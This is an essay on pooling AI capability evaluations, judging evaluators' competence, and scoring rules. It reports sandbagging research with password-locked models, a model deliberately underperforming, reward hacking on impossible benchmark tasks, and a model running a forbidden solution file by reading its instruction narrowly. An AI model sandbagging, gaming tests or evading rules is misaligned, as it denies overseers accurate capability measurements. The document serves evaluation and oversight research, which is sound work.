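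The pooled figure measures reach (which tasks a model can solve at least sometimes), not reliability (how often it solves them). Epoch AI makes the same distinction and recommends the 29% figure to anyone who wants to use a model on such problems. In a smaller example from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in a web app and six on Epoch AI's scaffold. Together these covered eight different problems, so it solved only four of them both times.

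The number of tasks a model solves at least once grows with the number of attempts, even if no procedure improves. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt, it will solve an average of 10 with one attempt at each and 41 with five. An organiser who pools results therefore has to state how many attempts the pool includes. Otherwise a model that twenty evaluators have tested will look more capable than one that only three have tested.

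Users may also fail to get a correct answer even when one of the model's attempts contains it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten leading models, found that making several attempts at a task in parallel brought limited gains because models could produce a right answer but fail to choose it. For a user who depends on the model to choose, 52.5% is too high a value to compare evaluators with.

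Pooling also collects false successes. Suppose the model cannot solve the nine tasks that the other evaluators added or the remaining 95, and each evaluator has a 2% chance of accepting a false success on any one of them. Together, five evaluators would accept false successes on about ten of these 104 tasks. All nine added successes could therefore be false, so they need as careful a review as E's.

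AISI reports both reach and reliability against the budget, so it doesn't have to choose between them. For the five evaluators, the organiser could report that the model has solved 105 of the tasks, then rerun each of those 105 several times to see how many it solves consistently.

### Stochastic frontier models

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate how much a firm could produce from its inputs, because most firms produce less than the maximum. Some early methods placed every firm on or below the estimated maximum, which made the estimate extremely sensitive to outliers. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, proposed separating bad luck, such as losing a crop to drought, from inefficiency, such as farming badly.

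Applied to AI scores, their model would be

score = capability + noise − shortfall.

The noise follows a normal distribution, and small shortfalls are more common than large ones. This model looks ideal for AI evaluators, except that it has no term for inflation.

Noise and shortfall are hard to tell apart because only their combined effect is visible. The model separates them using the shape of the data. Noise spreads scores equally in both directions, while shortfalls only lower them, so a long tail of low scores indicates large shortfalls. Scores of 30, 51, 52, 54 and 56% would fit this pattern, and the model would place capability near the top of the group.

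The actual scores of 30, 32, 34, 35 and 56% have a long tail in the opposite direction, toward high scores. Waldman proved in *A stationary point for the stochastic frontier likelihood* (1982) that, with such data, an estimate of zero shortfall fits better than any small positive one. The estimate of capability is then the ordinary average, 37.4%. By this analysis, no evaluator fell short, and E scored 18.6 points above the model's capability by luck.

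The result follows from how the model treats high scores. Horrace and Wang (2020) show in *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* that the largest values in a big sample come mainly from noise, since shortfalls can only lower a result. Attributing high scores mainly to noise is reasonable if most firms are close to the maximum, but it is a poor assumption for AI evaluators, who may nearly all use similar public scaffolds and share a large shortfall.

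Even in economics, an estimate of zero inefficiency is weak evidence that there is none. Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, simulated firms that really were inefficient. When the model's spread parameters for noise and inefficiency were equal, almost a third of samples of 100 firms and about 3.5% of samples of 1,000 had their long tail on the wrong side. They recommend collecting more data rather than changing the model. Horrace and Wright (2016), in *Stationary Points for Parametric Stochastic Frontier Models*, are more willing to conclude that there is no inefficiency, particularly when the sample is large.

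The disagreement hardly matters for a sample of five, and E's solutions are better evidence than the shape of the scores. If other evaluators can replay E's solutions to tasks that A, B, C and D failed, those four fell short.

An organiser could prevent the collapse by fixing the noise at 3.5 points instead of estimating it from the scores. An error of 18.6 points would then be more than five standard deviations, too large to be plausibly due to luck under the model. The best-fitting capability would be about 56%, but this is the same as the highest score and equally exposed to invalid successes.

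### Extrapolating the curve

E's score was still rising at the token limit, from 53% at 25 million tokens to 56% at 50 million. If each doubling of the budget added another 3 points, the model would reach 62% at 200 million tokens. If each doubling added half as much as the one before, the model would reach about 58% at 200 million and level off at 59%.

Two points on a curve can't show which of these forecasts is better. A straight line eventually fails, because it would pass 100%. Epoch AI's results for GPT-5 can be used to test both forecasts. The model had solved 29% of FrontierMath problems at least once after one run, 35% after two and 39% after four. A straight line that continued the average gain of about 5 points per doubling would have predicted 54% after 32 runs, but the actual figure was 46%. A forecast that assumed the gains would keep shrinking by 0.9 points per doubling, as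 they had from the first doubling to the second, would have predicted about 47%.

That forecast happens to be close, but other curves may behave differently. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that longer runs eventually reach a plateau. But the study left out methods that compress the earlier part of a run, so a different scaffold might get past the plateau.

How much extra spending helps also depends on the type of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with both the money and the tokens spent. On BOTS v1, which tests defensive security investigations, greater spending didn't reliably help, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score at a lower cost than some weaker models. A forecast based on one test could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

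Reviewing E's successes can also change the slope. The rise from 53% to 56% comes from only six tasks. If all six were among the 16 that reviewers rejected, the valid score was 48% at both budgets and there is no growth to extrapolate. If none of the six were rejected, the valid score rose from 45% to 48% and the slope is unchanged.

Errors in a test can make a model seem to have reached its limit. When Epoch AI estimated that the models of late 2025 would level off below 70% on FrontierMath, it allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for those models. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 problems that a later audit corrected and five that it removed, or 43% of the original 300.

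That leaves about 57% without known errors, the same share that the pooled runs had solved. Most of the problems that looked too hard probably had faulty statements or answers, though the match may be partly a coincidence, since models could have solved some of the problems that needed correction. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, scored 87% on the corrected version in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That score doesn't show what the older models could have done, but it does show that few of the corrected problems are too hard for any model.

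Extrapolation is most useful for deciding whether a larger test is worth running. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller budgets. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. Until such forecasts have a good record, the predictions of 58% and 62% for a larger budget are not a fair standard for evaluators who had 50 million tokens.

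### A model with known capability

The makers of a reference model build it to have a known capability on certain tasks, so nobody has to estimate its assigned value. Testing it doesn't give a value for the model that the five evaluators tested, but it can show how far each evaluator's results tend to fall short of the known capability.

An evaluator's shortfall on a reference model may not carry over exactly to another model, because a scaffold that suits the reference model may be a poor fit for the other, especially if the other is newer and can make better use of long runs. Suppose that all five evaluators test a reference model with a capability of 60%, and that A reports 35% and E reports 58%, which are shortfalls of 25 and 2 points. If the organiser adds these shortfalls to the evaluators' valid scores for the ordinary model, A's result implies a capability of 55% and E's implies 50%.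 The two would be equal if shortfalls carried over exactly, so at least one correction is wrong.

### Decisions that need an upper limit

Some decisions require evidence that a model can't do something. For example, a developer may have promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Finding that a model can solve at least 40% doesn't show that it can't solve 60%.

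The evaluators' successes give only lower bounds, so the only certain upper limit is 100%, and the model's range is 40% to 100%.

None of the rules based on observed successes can lower the top of that range, because the evaluators may all fall short of what the model can do. A model might also underperform on purpose during testing, which would lower every evaluator's score.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives an old example of such a shared shortfall. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. With a scaffold from a later project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Five evaluators using the earlier procedure would probably have agreed on a figure near 5%.

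How serious this is depends on the threat. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that evaluators with advantages over attackers might elicit enough of a model's abilities to assess the risk of people misusing it. They see no current way to justify the same assumption for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human evaluator knows how to elicit.

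### Safety margins

A developer can allow for an unknown shortfall in the measured score by acting before the score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and the margin is 10 points, the developer would introduce the stronger safeguards once the score reached 50%.

The case for a margin is that comparing a valid score directly with the threshold means assuming the shortfall is zero, the least cautious assumption. Results from larger budgets and better scaffolds show at least roughly how much scores can rise. A margin also lets a developer decide now, without waiting for proof that may never come.

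The organiser should start from E's valid score of 48% and add 1.645 × 3.5 points to allow for bad luck, which gives about 54%. The margin should start from this figure rather than the cautious lower limit of 40%. The lower limit protects readers from overestimating the model, but for a danger threshold, underestimating it is the worse mistake. Adding a margin of 5 points for shortfall gives 59%, just below the threshold, while adding 10 gives 64%, so the choice between them determines whether the model needs the stronger safeguards.

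The main objection is that nobody knows how large the margin should be. Barnett and Thiergart argue this about a related margin, the gap between early warning signs and a dangerous ability. The original versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks relied on the companies noticing the warning signs in time to act, but Barnett and Thiergart object that no method can predict how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one. The warning signs and the dangerous ability could appear together if both depend on some third factor, and better elicitation could suddenly reveal both.

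The same objection applies to a margin on scores. Adding 20 points to GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% would have given 25%, far below the 71% achieved with the later scaffold. A margin based on older models' gains may also be too small, because newer models tend to benefit more from larger budgets. But a very large margin would impose strict safeguards on many models that don't need them.

This objection is a strong reason not to treat a margin as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to have no margin, because a margin of zero is also a guess, and the evidence on elicitation contradicts it. The size of the margin could at least depend on how much elicitation work produced the score. A developer that has tried several scaffolds, fine-tuned the model and found that the score has stopped rising has a better case for a small margin than one that ran a single public scaffold. A fixed margin would favour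 the developer that made less effort, because its score would be lower.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate, and have outside experts review them. They propose that development stop if the justification is inadequate. Under such a rule, a developer that chose a margin of 5 points would have to explain why the model's true capability is unlikely to be more than 5 points above the best result anyone has found.

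## How to judge an evaluator's competence

Anyone who relies on an evaluator's test of a dangerous model needs to know whether the evaluator is competent, but they can't judge that from the score it reports for that model alone. When five evaluators tested one model on 200 tasks, D's score was one point from the median, but most of the group may share D's weakness. E elicited the most from the model but accepted 16 false successes that a more careful evaluator might have caught.

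Competence therefore depends on two error rates and a claim:

- how much of a model's capability the evaluator misses
- what share of false successes it accepts
- whether its stated conclusion goes no further than its evidence

An evaluator could avoid accepting false successes by rejecting every success, so its wrongful rejections have to count against it too. If the organiser uses the score after review, those rejections count as missed capability.

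A competent evaluator can report a low score. Suppose evaluator A gave the model 2 million tokens per task, and the model solved 30% of the tasks, with every success valid. After adjusting for luck, A claims that the model can solve at least 25% of such tasks within 2 million tokens. If A usually draws out most of what a model can do on that budget, it has done its job well, whatever evaluator E finds with 50 million tokens. Evaluator D would be less competent if it gave the model 50 million tokens, measured a score of 35% and concluded that the model could not exceed 40%.

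### Drawing out a known skill

To measure how much an evaluator misses, an organiser can use a reference model whose makers have trained it to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the model performs like a weaker one. The makers measure the skill with the password, and the evaluator has to draw it out without it. The result is

recovery = (elicited score − locked score) / (known score − locked score).

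If the model scores 25% when locked and 70% with the password, an evaluator who gets it to score 61% has recovered (61 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 80%, of the hidden skill.

The makers can measure recovery precisely only if they hide a large part of the skill. If the 61% comes from 200 tasks and the other two scores are exact, recovery has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. That would rise to about 34 points if the locked and known scores were only 10 points apart.

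Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, criticism of faulty code and a simple exercise in combining functions. In the programming experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, mainly by fine-tuning.

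On tasks with long written answers, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred training examples. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its own known score.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from whether its answers are right or wrong. This recovered most of the skill in programming and code criticism but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few right answers to learn from. An organiser must therefore decide whether to give evaluators good solutions, which can make the hidden skill much easier to find.

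*The Elicitation Game* (2025) added a harder lock, circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal signals when the password is missing. Prompting still drew out the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, though less easily than with an ordinary password lock. Combining several techniques helped. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning and training against refusals worked on the circuit-broken models.

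Activation steering failed in that study, but Le, Tan and Williams-King got a version of it to work in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). They set one of the model's internal signals to the value it has when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94–101% of the hidden gap on eleven password-locked models, and 99%, 94% and 44% on three models released with *The Elicitation Game*. The method failed on circuit-broken models. For the password-locked models, the honest values came from runs with the password, which an evaluator in a blind test would not have.

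Different methods can recover very different amounts of capability from the same model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Mistral models with both kinds of lock. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions.

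| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the opening of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Attention heads are the parts of a model that relate words to one another. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads whose links to related heads weakened most when the model hid its skill.

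An evaluator whose only method was to write the opening of the model's answer would look excellent on one circuit-broken model and poor on the other. Fine-tuning did much worse on the password locks than in earlier studies, perhaps because Niyigaba and colleagues used few examples. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials on the password-locked base model. An organiser should therefore use several reference models with different locks and repeat the tests.

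### How far an artificial lock resembles ordinary under-elicitation

A password lock may be easier to remove than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models can follow a simple rule about the password, while real failures may depend on context in more complicated ways. The researchers also trained the models specifically on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In the experiment with combined functions, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

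A more serious limitation is that these locks test only whether an evaluator can recover skills that a prompt could reveal. Disagreements between evaluators often come from differences in token budgets, tools and scaffolds. An evaluator could unlock every reference model by fine-tuning and still use a scaffold that loses track of long tasks. High recovery is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator would measure performance on such tasks well. If the evaluator had the time and access to do better, low recovery is stronger evidence of incompetence.

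To test scaffolds and tools, an organiser could use an ordinary older model for which someone has already found a much better procedure. The best valid score so far replaces the known score. If a bare prompt gets 20%, the best valid result is 56% and an evaluator gets 47% within the same budget, recovery is 27 / 36, or 75%. This figure may be too high, because an even better procedure may exist. The tasks should be private so the evaluator can't copy published solutions.

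Training can also push recovery above 100%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team built five models and another had to work out which were hiding skills. On a set of hacking tasks, giving a model called Oak the password raised its score by 13 points. In a later analysis, fine-tuning Oak on a single correct solution raised its score by about 35 points, which would be a recovery of about 270%. The training had improved Oak as well as unlocking it. Similar training added 10 points to the score of a model that was hiding nothing.

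An organiser can correct for this by applying the evaluator's training to the reference model with the password present. If this raises the known score from 70% to 78%, the evaluator's 61% means it recovered 36/53, or 68%, instead of 80%.

### Rejecting false successes

An organiser can measure how many false successes an evaluator accepts by including tasks that no honest work can pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the instructions. In one task, the correct result is 2 but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any program that passes has broken the specification, and its success is false even if the model only misunderstood the task.

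An altered test might still be passable by accident. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues therefore ran each altered test on the original correct solution and on the unchanged code. They discarded the task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests.

They then had two Claude models from 2025 review the records of passing runs. The reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects. In one case they missed, the task was to stop a program from preferring outdated option names. The model kept the preference, which the altered test required, and justified it as backward compatibility. Newer reviewers may do better, but evaluators can test their own reviewers the same way.

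Suppose a model passes 15 unsolvable tasks and the evaluator rejects 12 of those passes. The evaluator has accepted 20% of the false successes, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 48%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 64 cases. If the model rarely cheats, the organiser can instead give every evaluator the same set of finished records to review.

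An organiser can plant leaks to test whether an evaluator notices that a model had access to the answer. Efroni and two co-authors built shortcuts into 89 command-line tasks by leaving the solution and the tests in a folder that the model could open. The software logs access to those files, so an organiser can compare the log with the evaluator's verdicts.

As in AISI's experiments, a model's own account is not a reliable check. Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder, but it ran the solution file anyway, reasoning that the rule only prohibited reading. An evaluator that looked only at final reports would have caught the first case but might have missed the second.

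An organiser needs several kinds of trap, because a trap that no model falls into can't test an evaluator. In Efroni's study, four models cheated on at least 78% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on no more than 2% of those in EvilGenie, another benchmark.

Records of real cheating are also useful, if their labels are reliable. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets. But in *EvilGenie* (2025), people reviewed only the runs that an automated check had flagged and assumed the rest were honest. If an organiser used those labels, an evaluator that found a cheat the automated check had missed would appear to have raised a false alarm.

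The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026) was more thorough. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each counted case against the commands, the instructions and the grader. The audit lists eleven borderline cases separately, and an organiser should likewise leave borderline cases out of an evaluator's score.

The organiser also has to count false alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, describes a rule for detecting omissions that flagged 98.7% of notes without any. An AI evaluator could catch nearly every cheat in the same useless way. Suppose a model has 100 valid and 15 false successes on 200 tasks, so its valid score is 50%. Two evaluators review the same records:

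| | False successes rejected | Valid successes rejected | Score after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate reviewer | 12 of 15 | 6 of 100 | 48.5% |
| Strict reviewer | 14 of 15 | 40 of 100 | 30.5% |

The strict reviewer catches more false successes but reports a much less accurate score.

Evaluators should also reject successes that come from a lenient grader. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a model that was asked to write seven tests in an existing file. It wrote all seven but put them in a new file, and it still received credit. An organiser should therefore ask evaluators whether each success is valid, not whether the model cheated.

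### Comparing the claim with the evidence

The same result can support a careful claim and be misused for a careless one:

| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 30% valid successes with 2 million tokens, still rising at the limit | The model can solve at least about 25% of such tasks within 2 million tokens | The model cannot do the rest |
| A flat score from 25 to 50 million tokens with one scaffold | More tokens would probably add little with this scaffold | The model has reached its limit |
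| 56% of tasks passed, with no review of the records | The grader accepted 56% | The model can solve at least 50% |
| No success in 100 independent attempts at a task | This procedure probably succeeds less than 3% of the time | The model lacks the ability |

To check a claim, a reviewer needs the full procedure, the score at different budgets and a record of the settings the evaluator tried and discarded. NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to keep such a record and explain their final choice of settings. The UK's AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative as well as positive results from elicitation experiments.

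The discarded settings show how widely the evaluator searched. Suppose the evaluator reports a final score of 35%, and its record lists 40 prompts, all used with one scaffold and no tools. It can reasonably say that another prompt would probably add little, but not that the model cannot exceed 40%. If the evaluator also dropped a setting that scored 50% on the tuning tasks because it was expensive, then the 35% applies only to cheaper ways of using the model.

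Reviewers can judge these choices more easily if the evaluator recorded its plan beforehand. NAAIMES considers it best practice to write and approve the experiments and a draft report before testing begins. Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators also publish a card explaining what a higher score is supposed to mean.

Claims that a model lacks an ability need the closest scrutiny. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give no upper limit on capability unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. An evaluator that makes this claim should therefore explain why it expects the model to cooperate.

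In Taylor and colleagues' test, the evaluators were confidently wrong about two models. Before they had permission to train the models, they wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was hiding its skills by imitating a smaller model. They also put the probability that another model, Yew, was hiding skills at 95%. In fact, Yew was a copy of a small model they already trusted, with extra layers that did nothing.

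With enough reference models, an organiser can check an evaluator's confidence directly. If an evaluator makes 20 independent claims, each at 95% confidence, that a model has at least a given level of capability, about one should be wrong. If the 95% figure is accurate, six or more would be wrong only about 1 time in 3,000.

### Separating skill from resources and access

An evaluator may recover little of a model's capability because it lacked money, time or access rather than skill. In Taylor and colleagues' test, the evaluators first had 160 hours of staff time but could not train the five models, and they classified one correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they classified two correctly. They ran out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks. The later analysis suggests that such training would have exposed Oak, one of the five.

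To compare evaluators' competence, an organiser should measure how much of a hidden skill each recovers at equal cost, including staff time and computing. Suppose one evaluator recovers 80% of the skill for $20,000 and another recovers 60% for $2,000. If the first had recovered 45% by the time it had spent $2,000, the second did better at that price. The second might not keep its lead with a larger budget, so the organiser should compare them at several levels of spending.

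Access can matter as much as money. An outside evaluator that can only prompt a model can't fine-tune it or alter its internal signals, and in *The Elicitation Game* only training recovered the hidden capability of the circuit-broken programming models. To measure the effect of access, an organiser can give the same evaluator comparable reference models with different levels of access. If the evaluator typically recovers 50% of the hidden capability with prompts alone and 90% when it can fine-tune, restricted access accounts for much of what it misses when limited to prompts.

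Safeguards can also limit an outside evaluator's score. If they make a model refuse 30 of 200 tasks every time, the evaluator cannot report more than 85%, while the developer may have tested a version without safeguards. NAAIMES advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on. Before blaming an outside evaluator for a lower score, a reader should ask whether it had the same tools, time and unrestricted model as the developer.

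To judge how much a particular test may have missed, a reader needs to know how much capability the evaluator can recover under that test's conditions. Even a very skilled evaluator can miss a lot if the developer gives it three days and no way to train the model.

### What scoring rules reward

A prize for the highest score would give evaluators a reason not to look for cheating. E lost 8 points when reviewers removed its false successes, so a more careful review would have hurt its chances of winning. Penalizing evaluators for deviating from the group rewards copying, as scoring against the median does. Penalizing them for deviating from the developer's published figure would lead them to adjust their procedures until their results matched it.

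Even a test with known answers can reward exaggeration. To win Taylor and colleagues' game, the evaluators had to give a probability of at least 90% for every model that was hiding skills and no more than 50% for every other model. An evaluator that honestly put the probability at 70% would fail whether or not the model was hiding skills. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably led the evaluators to exaggerate.

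A better rule penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the model is hiding skills and 0 if it is not. Under this rule, an evaluator minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.27 if it says 95%.

A similar rule can reward honest lower bounds on a reference model:

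points = claimed lower bound − 20 × (any amount by which it exceeds the known capability).

An evaluator earns one point for each percentage point it claims, but loses 20 for each percentage point above the known capability. Raising the claim is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of it being too high is below 1 in 20. The evaluator gets the highest expected score by stating its honest 95% lower bound, and gains nothing by copying a cautious group. If the known capability is 60%, a claim of 50% earns 50 points, while a claim of 63% earns only 3.

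An evaluator could still benefit from false successes under this rule. If it validly elicited only 40% but claimed 55% because it failed to detect cheating, it would earn 55 points, since the claim is below the known 60%. The organiser therefore has to score separately how well the evaluator detects false successes. The organiser should also define the known capability as the best valid score with the password under the procedures the evaluators may use, including any training. Otherwise it would penalise an evaluator for improving the model by permitted means.

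### Checking results against the developer's score

NAAIMES advises evaluators to use a small exploratory set of tasks to check that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published results, and to investigate large discrepancies. This sensible precaution is meant to detect a faulty copy of the model, such as one whose host has cut its context length.

However, the suggested set is too small to find most faults. NAAIMES gives 2–5 tasks as an example. If the developer reports a 56% success rate, a working model would solve one or none of five tasks 12% of the time. A faulty copy that can solve only 35% of tasks would still solve two or more 57% of the time.

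A larger set would detect more faults, but it could also pull evaluators towards the developer's figure. An evaluator that first gets 35% will look for problems and may stop looking once it reaches 54%. If a lenient grader gives it 56% immediately, it may never look for problems. Its agreement with the developer is then not independent evidence that either score is right.

The two scores may not be comparable. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the models' developer found ways to cheat in all four agent benchmarks it used, through stored code history or web searches. The developer removed the code history from the affected tasks and reported scores on the corrected versions. An outside evaluator using the official versions could match those scores with weaker elicitation, because leaked answers would raise its results.

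Evaluators can keep the benefit of checking their result against the developer's score by recording their first result before they look at that score, and then listing every change they make. They should also review some of the results that match as carefully as those that don't. A short-answer test such as GPQA Diamond is better than long tasks for detecting a faulty copy of the model, because elicitation affects it less. If the evaluator matches the developer on that test but falls 20 points short on long software tasks, a faulty copy is a less likely explanation, though a limit on context length might show only on the long tasks.
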